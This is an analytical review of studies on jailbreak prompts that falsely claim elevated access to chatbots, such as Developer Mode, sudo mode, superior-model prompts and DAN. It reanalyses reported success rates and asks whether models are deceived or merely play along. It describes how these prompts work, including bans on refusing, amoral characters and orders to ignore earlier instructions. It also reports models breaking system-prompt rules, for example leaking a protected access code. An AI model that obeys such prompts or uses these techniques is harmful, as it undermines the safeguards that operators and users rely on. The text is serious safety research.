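None of the parts the researchers removed was a claim of access, so the study cannot measure what such a claim contributes. It shows that a prompt can be among the most effective of its time by relying on a character and a ban on refusing. An amoral character is a role, but it can also be read as a claim about the model's limits, because describing the character as free of ethical and legal limits comes close to saying that the limits do not apply. The second version of the superior-model prompt makes that claim directly.

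Wei and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between prompts that claim elevated access and those that don't. AIM, a persona prompt without the claim that shares its name with the character in Yu and colleagues' ablation, got GPT-4 to answer 75% of the harmful requests. Two versions of Developer Mode, which makes the claim, got answers to 53% and 50%. On Claude v1.3, AIM and one version of Developer Mode failed every time, while the other version succeeded with 9% of the requests. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained this model to refuse harmful role play, and the model refused even a harmless request inside a role-play prompt. If so, that training seems to have stopped most of the Developer Mode attempts too, which suggests that the model treated the fake mode much like any other character.

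Comparisons between whole prompts are poor evidence about the effect of any one part, because the prompts differ in many ways at once. Yu and colleagues found that longer prompts tended to succeed slightly more often, with a correlation of about 0.21, so a claim of access could appear to help only because it makes the prompt longer. Liu and colleagues reported a success rate for each of the three kinds of privilege escalation, but nearly all of those prompts also involve pretending, so the rates don't isolate the effect of the claim.

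A cleaner experiment would test one forbidden question with every combination of a claim of access, a character and a ban on refusing. This would take eight versions, including one with none of the three. Neutral text could replace each missing element to keep the lengths equal. Comparing the versions with and without the claim would measure its effect and show whether it works only when combined with another element. Existing evidence shows that a ban on refusing has an effect of its own, but does not yet show this for a claim of access.

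### Whether the model is deceived or plays along

A chatbot that answers after a false claim of access could resemble a person deceived into handing a document to a fake inspector, or an actor handing a prop to another actor who plays an inspector. Its reply would look the same in both cases.

A model can be called deceived if it processes the prompt as it would if the user really had permission, and its answer depends on this. This need not imply that the model has conscious beliefs. A model plays along if it continues the kind of text the prompt has set up, without any internal change in how it ranks the user. Better information about who has access might stop a model from being deceived, but would do little for one that never relied on the claim being true. Developers who train models to disregard such claims would also need to know which of the two habits to train away.

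The wording of the prompts is some evidence that a model can play along with a claim of access without being deceived by it. The best-known Developer Mode prompt asked ChatGPT to pretend that it had the mode, so ChatGPT did not have to accept that the mode was available, and the prompt still worked on many requests. A prompt that asserts a live administrator mode might work differently.

Asking the chatbot whether it believed the claim cannot settle the matter, because the same conversation also influences that answer. Replies do not often mention a problem unprompted, either. In Geng and colleagues' formatting conflicts, between 0.1% and 20.3% of the models' replies mentioned the contradiction. Laddha and colleagues searched for telltale phrases and found a rate of 2.92% at most.

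Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used these reasoning traces to find where a model went wrong when it disobeyed a higher-ranking instruction. The model might have missed the relevant instruction, or found the instructions but ranked them wrongly, for example by mistaking the source of one. It might also have reasoned correctly and then given an answer that broke the rule it had just identified.

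If a false claim of access deceives a model, its reasoning trace should show that it ranked the instructions wrongly. Wrong ranking was the main failure of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the safety tests, which included attempts to extract protected text or obtain access. In most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's safety failures, the model reasoned correctly and then gave an answer that broke the rule. In one case, a system prompt forbade the model to reveal an invented access code. The model noted the prohibition in its reasoning but then included the code while describing its instructions. The trace contains no sign that it mistook the user for somebody with permission.

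Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT showed a similar gap between what it recognized and what it did in a simpler test. The system prompt required English, and the user asked for French. As Kariyappa and Suh inserted more unrelated conversation between the two instructions, the share of responses that followed the system prompt fell from 61.7% to zero. But when they asked the model directly whether the instructions conflicted, it almost always answered correctly.

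Both results show that a model can break a rule without losing track of it, but they do not establish that false claims of access usually work this way. Kariyappa and Suh did not separate such claims from other attacks. They also treat a reasoning trace as useful evidence that may not record everything the model computed.

Interpretability research tries to avoid that problem by examining the model's computation directly. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of cases where it conflicted with the user. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow, 17 percentage points better than a classifier given only basic facts about each conflict. By adjusting that activity, the researchers raised obedience to the system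 prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. The model's tendency to favor users therefore did not come from an inability to represent the conflict.

Zeng and colleagues instead intervened in a model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier parts of the text. In a typical failure they examined, attention concentrated on the user's instruction, especially in the later stages of processing. For each head, their method calculates how much the system prompt and the user's instruction each contribute to the first word of the reply. Where the user's instruction contributes more, the method strengthens the stored information from the system prompt and weakens the information from the user. In Geng and colleagues' tests of conflicting instructions, the rate at which models followed the system prompt rose from below 18% to as much as 92%.

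The model evidently still contained the information needed to obey. But the researchers had to specify which instruction deserved priority, so their method's success does not show that the model itself represented that priority. In Zeng's earlier study, adjustments meant to restore the system prompt's authority strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, and *Who is In Charge?* reports that even adjustments in random directions increased compliance. An intervention can therefore change a model's behaviour without locating where the model represents authority.

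There is also evidence that the model may be deceived. Laddha and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which probes of a model's internal activity classified inserted text by the role it imitated. If the model relies on that signal, it could mistake text in the style of a privileged message for a real one. The result may not extend to a user who writes in an ordinary voice that administrator mode is on, because that text imitates a role less closely.

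Researchers could test for deception more directly by comparing false claims with real grants of access. They would first train a probe to distinguish conversations in which the system prompt grants wider access from those in which it does not. They would then apply the probe to conversations in which only the user claims such access, and to others in which the user openly proposes a game about having it. The model would have been deceived, in the sense that matters here, if the false claim produced the same internal signal as a real grant, the game did not, and removing the signal made the model refuse again. If the model answered in all three cases but the signal appeared only with the real grant, it would be playing along with the user.

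Simpler tests need no access to the model's internals. A researcher could state in the system prompt that no administrator mode exists and that any user who announces one is mistaken. A deceived model should then refuse more often, because it would no longer believe the claim, while a model that goes along with the claim without believing it should change less. But the added sentence also acts as an instruction to resist, so the researcher would need a control with an equally firm sentence about something else. The researcher could also vary the claim's plausibility. If an absurd claim worked as well as a believable one, it would be hard to argue that the model had been deceived.

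## The 2023 study that measured the three kinds separately

Liu and colleagues sorted 78 prompts by kind, tested them all on ChatGPT's models and calculated a success rate for each kind. Their preprint, posted on 23 May 2023, gave rates of 93.5% for simulated jailbreaking, 93.3% for superior-model prompts and 85.0% for sudo mode. These three rates are based on 14 prompts, tested on what was almost certainly an early version of GPT-3.5, so they don't measure how well false claims of access work in general.

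### How the researchers ran the test

Liu and colleagues took eight scenarios from OpenAI's list of disallowed uses: illegal activities, harmful content, fraud and deception, adult content, political campaigning, violations of privacy, high-risk government decisions, and "unlawful practices" such as unqualified medical advice. They wrote five questions for each scenario, 40 in all, and inserted every question into every prompt. They sent each of the 3,120 combinations five times each to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, the two models that ran ChatGPT at the time.

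78 prompts × 40 questions × 5 repetitions × 2 models = 31,200 queries

The researchers repeated each query because they left the models on a default setting that makes replies vary between runs. The experiment cost about $400. Three of the researchers judged the replies by hand.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, a revised version of the study by Liu, Deng and colleagues, appeared at a workshop in July 2024. It says that the judges checked only whether the chatbot gave a coherent response, not whether the response was accurate or would work in practice. If the judges applied the same rule in 2023, a success means only that the chatbot answered, and the answer may have been useless.

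Privilege escalation appeared in 14 of the 78 prompts, or about 18%. The workshop paper's text gives this number as five and lists 14 for another group, but its diagram shows 14 for privilege escalation, and the preprint's percentage also corresponds to 14. The diagram divides the 14 into ten superior-model prompts, two sudo-mode prompts and two simulated-jailbreak prompts. Thirteen of the 14 were also pretending prompts.

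### Two scenarios with nothing to break

The models answered the questions about political campaigning and government decisions every time, with or without a jailbreak prompt. One question was how best to reach young voters, and another was how the police can get information from suspects without violating their constitutional rights. OpenAI's policy banned mass-produced campaign material and the use of its models for high-risk decisions in law enforcement, but an ordinary answer to either question would not obviously violate that policy.

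Liu and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had not restricted these two scenarios. They declined to draw conclusions from them but left both in the averages. A jailbreak prompt cannot get past a limit that does not exist, so these attempts do not measure whether the prompts work. The researchers saw a more extreme form of the problem in a pilot test of two of Meta's LLaMA models, where every jailbreak prompt "succeeded" because the models had no mechanism for blocking prohibited questions.

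If a prompt succeeds *r* per cent of the time in the six restricted scenarios and always succeeds in the other two, its average success rate over all eight is (6*r* + 200) ÷ 8 per cent. A prompt that never got past a restriction would therefore still average 25 per cent.

Leaving the two scenarios out gives a better estimate. For sudo mode, the preprint lists these successes out of 50 attempts per scenario: 42 for adult content, 42 for illegal activities, 44 for fraud, 31 for unlawful practices, 43 for harmful content and 38 for privacy. The total is 240 out of 300, or 80.0%. The last column of the table below gives percentages calculated the same way for the other kinds. These percentages are based on the preprint's counts but do not appear in the preprint.

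| Pattern | Prompts | All eight scenarios, as reported | Six restricted scenarios, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jailbreaking | 2 | 93.5% (374 of 400) | 91.3% (274 of 300) |
| Superior model | 10 | 93.3% (1,866 of 2,000) | 91.1% (1,366 of 1,500) |
| Sudo mode | 2 | 85.0% (340 of 400) | 80.0% (240 of 300) |
| Character role play | 70 | 87.4% (12,236 of 14,000) | 83.2% (8,736 of 10,500) |
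| Research experiment | 2 | 92.8% (371 of 400) | 90.3% (271 of 300) |

The order of the three kinds stays the same, but all the rates fall, and the rate for sudo mode falls the most. Sudo mode succeeds less often than ordinary role play in both columns, although declaring an administrator mode is the most literal claim of access among the three. Prompts that present the question as part of a scientific experiment, which the researchers class as pretending, succeed about as often as the two most successful kinds of privilege escalation.

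The rows overlap because one prompt can have several patterns. Only eight of the 78 prompts lack character role play, so at least six of the 14 privilege-escalation prompts must also be in the role-play row. Comparing the 14 prompts that claim access with the 64 that do not avoids this overlap. In the restricted scenarios, the 14 succeeded in 1,880 of 2,100 attempts, or 89.5%. Subtracting those from the preprint's total for GPT-3.5-Turbo leaves 7,823 successes in 9,600 attempts for the other 64, or 81.5%. The difference of eight percentage points is rough, since it combines two tables that do not fully agree, and ten of the 14 prompts are of one kind.

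Either figure is far above the rate for plain questions. Without a jailbreak prompt, GPT-4 answered 58 of 200 attempts (29%), but 50 of those came from the two unrestricted scenarios. In the other six scenarios it answered eight of 150 (about 5%), and five of those eight concerned adult content. With jailbreak prompts, it answered 66% in the same six scenarios. The workshop paper adds a GPT-3.5 baseline of 78 of 200, or 28 of 150 (19%) without the unrestricted scenarios. The prompts clearly had a large effect on both models, though how much of that effect came from claims of access is a separate question.

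### Which model the rates describe

The researchers tested two models, but the number of attempts shows that the rates for each kind cover only one. Each prompt carried five questions per scenario, and the researchers sent each question five times, which makes 25 attempts per scenario for one model and 50 for two. Only one prompt in the collection uses translation, and the preprint lists 25 attempts per scenario for it. The 1,750 attempts for character role play likewise equal 70 prompts times 25.

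The row of totals at the bottom of the same table is the sum of the ten patterns, so a prompt with three patterns counts three times. The prompts happen to average two patterns each, so the row is based on 3,900 attempts per scenario, the same number that 78 prompts would produce on two models. A reader could therefore mistake the sum for a total for two models.

The rates for the three kinds come from one model and fit GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker of the two models. They cannot be GPT-4's, because the table lists 12,236 successes for role-play prompts alone, while GPT-4 gave only 11,638 successful answers to all 78 prompts together. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave 13,603. The preprint contains no corresponding rates for GPT-4.

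The fit is not perfect. For unlawful practices, the role-play prompts succeeded 1,284 times and the eight remaining prompts could have added at most 200 successes, so the total should be no higher than 1,484. The preprint lists 1,546 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The privacy total also exceeds its maximum, by five. Some of these counts must be wrong or listed under the wrong heading.

The text of the preprint also contains a mistake that makes GPT-4 look weaker than it was. Liu and colleagues write that its average jailbreak success rate "remains high at 87.20%". Their own counts yield a different figure:

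- GPT-3.5-Turbo: 13,603 ÷ 15,600 = 87.2%
- GPT-4: 11,638 ÷ 15,600 = 74.6%

The figure in the text is therefore for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and elsewhere in the preprint the researchers give the correct 74.6% for GPT-4. In the restricted scenarios alone, the rates were 82.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 66.1% for GPT-4. The largest improvement was in harmful content, where GPT-4 answered 45% of attempts and GPT-3.5-Turbo 73%. The researchers suspected that GPT-4's better grasp of meaning helped it recognise what it was being led to write, but they couldn't look inside the model to check.

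The workshop paper does not settle these discrepancies, because it leaves out the three rates by kind and the 87.2%, and reports mainly on later versions of the models. Its introduction also contradicts its table. The introduction gives baseline rates of 39% for GPT-4 and 29% for GPT-3.5, and describes both as rates for adult content. The table gives 29% for GPT-4 and 39% for GPT-3.5, across all eight scenarios.

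### Three hundred attempts with two prompts

The 300 attempts for sudo mode come from two prompts, each of which the researchers tried five times on each of 30 restricted questions. A rate of 80% would have a margin of error between four and five percentage points if the attempts were independent. But repeating a query shows only how reliably that prompt works, not how well a different sudo-mode prompt would work.

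The preprint shows how differently the two sudo-mode prompts performed. For each question, Liu and colleagues list the average number of successes in five tries, followed by the spread among the prompts of that kind. With only two prompts, these two numbers determine both scores. For one question about unlawful practices, the entry is 2.5 ± 2.5, which means that one prompt worked all five times and the other never did. For another question, the entry is 3.5 ± 1.5, so one prompt worked five times and the other twice.

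The same calculation for all 30 restricted questions shows that, on every question, at least one of the two prompts succeeded in all five of its attempts. The entries do not identify the prompts, but by far the simplest explanation is that the same one succeeded every time. If so, the 80% average hides a large difference between the two sudo-mode prompts, since one succeeded in 150 of 150 attempts and the other in 90 of 150. The study would have reported a 100% success rate for sudo mode if the website's users had posted only the first prompt, and 60%, among the lowest rates of any pattern, if they had posted only the second.

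The two simulated-jailbreak prompts were closer together. Even if one prompt had the better score on every question, their rates would be about 97% and 85%. But two prompts are a small sample, and a third might have done much worse. The evidence is strongest for superior-model prompts, which had ten examples.

The researchers also used these spreads to judge robustness, which they describe as consistent behaviour over repeated attempts, and they rated simulated jailbreaking among the most robust patterns. But the spread measures how much results differ between prompts, not whether one prompt gives the same result twice. For example, the single translation prompt worked in only one of five tries on some questions, yet its spread is listed as zero because there was no second prompt to compare it with.

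With so few prompts, the rates also depend on how the researchers classified each one. In the workshop paper, Liu and colleagues label their short Developer Mode prompt "superior model", though it sounds like a sudo mode. Neither version of the study gives that prompt's individual score. Moving it to sudo mode would have put the sudo mode rate in the restricted scenarios somewhere between 57% and 87%, depending on how well the prompt did. Sudo mode could therefore have ranked anywhere from near the bottom of the table to above role play.

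### Two explanations that the design cannot separate

Liu and colleagues offer two reasons why simulated jailbreaking and superior-model prompts performed best. Both kinds are designed to gain the highest possible level of access, which makes a successful jailbreak more powerful. They also tend to include pretending, which makes them more complex, and the researchers infer that this complexity makes them stronger.

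The first reason treats a chatbot like an operating system, but a prompt doesn't gain elevated access to a chatbot. Sudo mode also came last of the three, even though its name refers to root privileges. It should have done very well if merely claiming a higher rank made a prompt more effective.

Complexity does not explain the results well either. The least effective pattern in the preprint asks ChatGPT to predict the output of a small computer program with the forbidden question hidden inside. Its success rate was 69% across all eight scenarios, which the researchers attribute to its complexity, because ChatGPT sometimes explained the code and ignored the question. Complexity would need to be measured separately to explain both the best and the worst results, but the researchers did not count the words, instructions or techniques in each prompt and compare the count with the prompt's success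 rate.

Even with such a measure, the collection would be a poor test of either idea, because nearly every prompt in it involves pretending. The two sudo-mode prompts and the two simulated-jailbreak prompts all combine the claim with a role or a fictional scene, and the prompts without a claim have different characters, rules and lengths. The gap of eight percentage points between prompts with and without a claim could come from any of these differences, or from a few popular texts that people had already refined.

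### Four versions of DAN

The preprint comes closest to comparing similar prompts in its section on successive versions of the DAN prompt. Liu and colleagues made 200 attempts with each of the four versions. As before, 50 of the 200 concerned unrestricted scenarios and were certain to succeed, so the last column excludes them.

| Version | Successes out of 200 | Restricted scenarios only, recalculated |
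|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 93 (46.5%) | 43 of 150 (28.7%) |
| DAN 7.0 | 196 (98.0%) | 146 of 150 (97.3%) |
| DAN 8.6 | 197 (98.5%) | 147 of 150 (98.0%) |
| DAN 9.0 | 200 (100%) | 150 of 150 (100%) |

The researchers explain this by saying that OpenAI had begun to block the older versions, which drove users to write new ones. That is plausible, and users at the time described a similar contest, but testing the four prompts at one point in time cannot establish it. DAN 5.0 might have worked well when it was new and then lost its effect, or it might always have been a weaker prompt. Only a test on an older version of the model could show which is true.

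The numbers also don't show steady improvement. Nearly all the difference is between versions 5.0 and 7.0, and the three later versions are within four successes of one another. Versions 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6 share a creation date, so only the version numbers indicate their order.

DAN 5.0 and DAN 7.0 share a name and a basic story, but DAN 5.0 got past the restrictions in fewer than a third of attempts and DAN 7.0 in nearly all of them. This difference is several times larger than the differences between the three kinds of privilege escalation.

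### The same prompts on later models

OpenAI updated both models in June 2023, and the researchers ran all 78 prompts again. The workshop paper covers 62,400 queries to four model versions, two from March and two from June. It is inconsistent about which version was which, but the results make sense if the "latest" models are those from June.

On these later models, two of the three kinds went from strong to weak. Simulated jailbreaking succeeded in 50% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 19% on GPT-4, the lowest rate of any pattern on GPT-4. Sudo mode succeeded in 48.5% and 21%. These averages again include the government decisions scenario, where the models still answered everything. Without it, the rates are about 43% on GPT-3.5 and 7% on GPT-4 for simulated jailbreaking, and about 41% and 10% for sudo mode.

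Superior-model prompts did better, though their exact success rate is unclear. Liu and colleagues rank them below a pattern that averaged 54% on GPT-3.5, but also report that they exceeded 70% in five named scenarios. Those rates and the guaranteed successes on government decisions would put the average above 56%, so the two statements can't both be right. On GPT-4, their ranking puts the superior-model rate between 21% and 32%.

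The researchers compared the March and June versions using Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive here if a prompt tended to succeed more often on the older version. On GPT-4, it was 0.65 for sudo mode and 0.59 for simulated jailbreaking, compared with 0.40 for character role play, so effectiveness declined more for the first two. On GPT-3.5, the values were similar, at 0.31, 0.36 and 0.30 respectively.

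The researchers' interpretation changed with the results. In the preprint, they suggested that aiming for the highest access made a prompt strong. In the workshop paper, they suggest that the models' safety systems can detect direct attempts at elevated access, and that subtler attempts are more likely to succeed. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had taught its models to recognise such claims in the meantime. But the later results come from the same two sudo-mode and two simulated-jailbreak prompts, which had been on a public website for months. OpenAI may instead have trained its models on those exact prompts, or on role play in general, which would produce the same rates.

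A separate test supports the finding that GPT-4 became harder to jailbreak between March and June. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, using AIM, the persona prompt with the most votes on Jailbreak Chat, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. AIM does not claim elevated access, so GPT-4's new resistance was not limited to prompts that do. GPT-3.5 hardly changed, answering 100% in March and 96% in June, even though Liu and colleagues found that their prompts overall had become less effective on it.

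Outside researchers can no longer rerun the 78 prompts on the model that produced the preprint's three rates. OpenAI planned to keep the March versions available until 13 June 2024, according to its *Function calling and other API updates*. *Deprecation notice*, a list on the company's developer forum, gives 13 September 2024 as the shutdown date for both tested GPT-3.5 versions.

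## What other tests found, and why their figures differ

In other tests, prompts that claim elevated access succeeded from 0% to 99% of the time. Wei and colleagues tried two versions of Developer Mode, the best-known sudo-mode prompt, and *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a larger family of prompts built around it. Yu and colleagues measured broader categories that mix such claims with other techniques, as did Giarrusso and colleagues. Unlike Liu and colleagues, none of these teams reported separate rates for all three kinds of claim, but their designs differ enough to show what raises or lowers a success rate.

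### Developer Mode prompts in 2023

Wei and colleagues took four prompts from Jailbreak Chat on 13 April 2023, choosing the top two by votes and the top two by the site's own score. Two of the four were versions of Developer Mode, labelled A and B in the table. They put each of their 32 harmful requests to each model once, with the model set to always choose the most probable next token.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
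|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak prompt | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Developer Mode A | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Developer Mode B | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| AIM (persona, no claim of access) | 97% | 75% | 0% |

On GPT-4, the two versions of Developer Mode succeeded on 17 and 16 of the 32 requests. Thirty-two requests are too few to show which version works better, since the 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 32 runs from about 36% to 69%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, version B did as well as AIM, but on GPT-4 AIM did much better than both versions. The fourth prompt, the unscrupulous character, failed on all 32 requests when GPT-4 received it as a user message. It had been among the site's highest-rated prompts, so popularity was a poor guide to how well a prompt worked on GPT-4.

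Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. They grouped prompts with similar wording and found eleven large families. The family they call "Advanced" centres on Developer Mode, and its earliest prompt dates from 8 February 2023. Its prompts contain the usual claim of access, cover story and order to invent answers, and also tell ChatGPT to ignore its earlier instructions. They average 934 tokens, more than twice the length of prompts in the original DAN family.

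For the main test, the researchers combined five prompts from each family with 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy disallowed. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the researchers reviewed them. They asked each question five times with each prompt and counted a reply as a success only if it answered the question. The best Advanced prompt succeeded in 99.4% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 98.9% on GPT-4.

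That is almost twice the rate that Wei and colleagues found on GPT-4, even though Shen and colleagues defined success more strictly. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, because 98.9% is the score of the best prompt in the family. The 55 prompts from all eleven families averaged 68.5% on GPT-4. The questions also differed, and those in Wei and colleagues' test resembled examples that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in safety training.

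The best prompt in another family, "Toxic", did about as well, with 99.2% on GPT-3.5 and 99.9% on GPT-4. A demand for profanity in every sentence distinguishes that family, so a near-perfect score does not seem to have required Developer Mode. Prompts in a third family, "Exception", assert that the conversation is exempt from the usual ethical rules, which resembles a claim of access but involves no special mode or superior model.

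### Prompts that simulate another AI

Yu and colleagues tested their 448 prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 through an API, which lets software send text to a model. They combined the prompts with 161 questions of six types, such as hate speech and malware. Testing every combination would have cost too much, so they sampled evenly across the categories and collected five replies to each combination they tried.

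Two annotators labelled each reply as a refusal, an uninformative reply, a general answer or a detailed answer, and a third annotator settled disagreements. Every reply except a refusal counted as a success.

| Category | Prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Several strategies combined | 37 | 29% |
| Virtual AI simulation | 218 | 27% |
| Role play | 141 | 24% |
| Disguised intent, such as a claim to be doing research | 10 | 21% |
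| Structured response, such as a translation | 42 | 20% |

Superior Mode is only one of three patterns in the category, and the other two do not have to involve a claim of privilege, so the 27% is not a success rate for superior-model prompts.

The category's lead over ordinary role play is also small. Its prompts were the longest on average, at 434 tokens against 355 for the whole collection, and longer prompts tended to succeed slightly more often. The type of question affected the success rate more than the type of prompt did. Prompts that simulate another AI succeeded 14% of the time on questions about explicit content and 38% of the time on misinformation. The ten prompts that disguised the user's intent did slightly better there, at 39%.

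These rates are far below those for Developer Mode, even though uninformative replies counted as successes. Yu and colleagues had removed prompts with negative votes, but they still averaged over hundreds of prompts of uneven quality. The four prompts that worked on all three models were exceptions, with average success rates above 50%, and one of them is in the virtual AI category.

### Students against a small Italian model

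Giarrusso and colleagues organised an exercise in which 48 students wrote most of their prompts themselves. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on Italian and English text. Across nine tasks, some students tried to obtain harmful information or biased statements, and others tried to extract a secret word or part of the system prompt.

Privilege escalation succeeded in 11 of the 100 conversations that used it. Students who asked without any recognisable technique succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations.

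| | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | 11 of 100 | 11.0% | 6% to 19% |
| No technique | 7 of 110 | 6.4% | 3% to 13% |
| Difference | | 4.6 points | −3 to +13 points |

The confidence intervals were calculated from the published counts. The interval for the difference includes zero, so the data are compatible with privilege escalation having no effect, and also with it roughly tripling the success rate. The real uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats every conversation as independent, even though the same students held many of them.

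The 100 conversations also do not isolate the effect of claiming access. The full set of 1,364 conversations has 2,296 labels across seven families of techniques, so a student who declared an administrator mode may well have added role play or an order to ignore earlier instructions. The family that includes claims of access also includes requests typed in capitals. The tasks differed in difficulty too. Attempts to get Minerva to break an arbitrary restriction in its system prompt had a success rate of 48%, compared with under 14% for all conversations. A technique that students used more often on that task would look more effective than it was.

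Among the seven families, privilege escalation ranked second from last, ahead of disguising a request through spelling or encoding. Conversations without privilege escalation succeeded slightly more often, in 174 of 1,264 cases (13.8%). DAN prompts, which the researchers count under other families, worked in 7 of 22 conversations (32%), but the sample is so small that the confidence interval runs from 16% to 53%.

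Minerva is a small research model, so its results can't stand in for those of a leading commercial chatbot. Attacks may also have a low success rate on a small model because it misunderstands elaborate prompts, rather than because it resists them. Wei and colleagues found that some complex attacks that worked on GPT-4 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the weaker model could not follow them.

### Ten replies under three definitions of success

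Sudo-mode prompts often ask a chatbot to announce that it is in developer mode. A chatbot that does this but then gives no information has neither refused nor answered. Suppose a researcher collects ten replies to a forbidden question and counts the successes separately under the rules of three of the studies.

| Reply | Number | Yu and colleagues: anything but a refusal | Wei and colleagues: any on-topic answer | Shen and colleagues: answers the actual question |
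|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announces developer mode, gives no information | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Describes the subject in general terms | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives specific instructions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Success rate | | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The chatbot's behaviour is the same in all three columns. Yu and colleagues defend the loosest rule by arguing that a model violates its safety policy if it fails to reject a malicious question, and that any engagement gives an attacker something to build on. That rule suits a developer who wants to know whether refusals are reliable, but someone who wants to know how much harm a prompt could cause needs a rule closer to the one in the last column. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a chatbot is asked how to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and a reply that explains what a botnet is but not how to create one counts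 as a failed jailbreak.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that loose scoring has misled the field. Papers often claimed success rates near 100%, but their scoring methods significantly overstated success compared with human judgement. The researchers also found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so a prompt can overcome a refusal but also worsen the answer. This finding is about jailbreaks in general and does not show how much a claim of access in particular worsens an answer.

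Their alternative, StrongREJECT, is a set of forbidden questions with an automatic evaluator. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a version of it. A language model classifies the reply as a refusal or not, then rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. One scoring method gives refusals 0 and, for other replies, rescales the average of the two ratings to run from 0 to 1. In the invented example, the three empty announcements might get the lowest ratings and score 0. A general description rated 3 for convincing and 2 for specific would score (3 + 2 − 2) ÷ 8, or about 0.38, and the specific instructions could score 1. The ten replies would average about 0.18, much closer to the strictest success rate than to the loosest.

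Even this method does not directly score whether an answer is true. The judge has to mention the answer's errors when it gives its reasoning, but no separate rating depends on them, and its instructions are to choose the higher rating when in doubt. A fluent, detailed and false answer could therefore do well. Developer Mode and DAN prompts might produce such answers when they demand invented facts.

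The choice of judge can also change the result. *JailbreakEval* (2024) examines how automatic evaluators disagree about whether the same attempts succeeded. JailbreakBench, a standard procedure for comparing jailbreaks, uses the safeguard classifier Llama Guard as its judge. *JailbreakEval* argues that using a common judge makes comparisons consistent but doesn't make the judgements correct, and that the judge's errors may favour some kinds of attack over others.

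### Questions a model would answer anyway

Shen and colleagues had a milder version of the problem that the two unrestricted scenarios caused for Liu and colleagues. On GPT-3.5, plain questions succeeded 41% of the time, mostly because the model would discuss subjects such as political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice. Across the 13 scenarios, the same jailbreak prompts had very different results where plain questions often succeeded than where they succeeded less often.

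| Scenarios on GPT-3.5, recalculated | Plain questions | With jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Six where plain questions succeeded less than 15% of the time | 9% | 60% |
| The other seven | 69% | 76% |
| All 13 | 41% | 69% |

Jailbreak prompts raised the success rate substantially in the first group, which includes fraud, malware and physical harm. In the second group they added little and sometimes lowered it. Questions about political lobbying succeeded 97% of the time when asked plainly and 90% of the time with a jailbreak prompt. A long story about an unrestricted AI can distract a model from a question it would otherwise have answered.

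The best Advanced prompt succeeded in 90% of attempts on Dolly, an open model whose developer had not used human feedback to train it to refuse. This is also weak evidence that the prompt works, because Dolly answered 86% of the questions without any jailbreak prompt.

### Asking again

If each attempt had a 27% chance of success and the attempts were independent, counting a question as answered when any of five attempts works would raise the success rate to 79%.

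Yu and colleagues' results suggest a much smaller effect. They scored replies from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer, and recorded the score of the most harmful reply in each set of five. For prompts that simulate another AI, these recorded scores averaged 0.91, with a standard deviation of 1.32. If that deviation describes the differences between individual sets of replies, we can roughly reconstruct the distribution of scores from these two numbers.

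Call the best score *x*. The quantity *x*(3 − *x*) equals 0 if the best reply was a refusal or a detailed answer, and 2 if it was one of the two grades in between. Its average is

3 × 0.91 − (0.91² + 1.32²) ≈ 0.16

so about 8% of the sets had an in-between reply as their best. To bring the average score up to 0.91, another 25% to 28% must have contained a detailed answer. In total, about a third of the sets contained at least one reply that was not a refusal, compared with 27% of individual replies. Most combinations of prompt, question and model either worked repeatedly or failed every time, and asking again seldom changed the outcome.

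The reconstruction also suggests that the loose definition of success inflated these results less than the invented example might imply. When a prompt got past a refusal at all, the best of the five replies was usually detailed.

Changing the prompt helped far more than repeating it. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered all 32 of their requests under at least one of 28 attacks, while no single attack succeeded on more than 94%. Claude v1.3 also answered every request under at least one attack, although both AIM and Developer Mode A had failed on it completely. The success rate of one prompt is therefore a poor measure of how well a model withstands a persistent person with many prompts.

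### Model versions and finished products

OpenAI kept several dated versions of GPT-3.5 available, so Shen and colleagues could run the same prompts and questions on three of them. The last column of the table uses whichever prompt worked best in each scenario.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain questions | Average of 55 prompts | Best prompt per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
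| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Very little changed between March and June, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou also found only a small change when they tested AIM on GPT-3.5. By November, the average success rate for jailbreak prompts had fallen sharply. The rate for plain questions stayed the same, so OpenAI had not made the model stricter about the subjects themselves. A user was now four times as likely to get an answer by asking plainly as by adding a jailbreak prompt.

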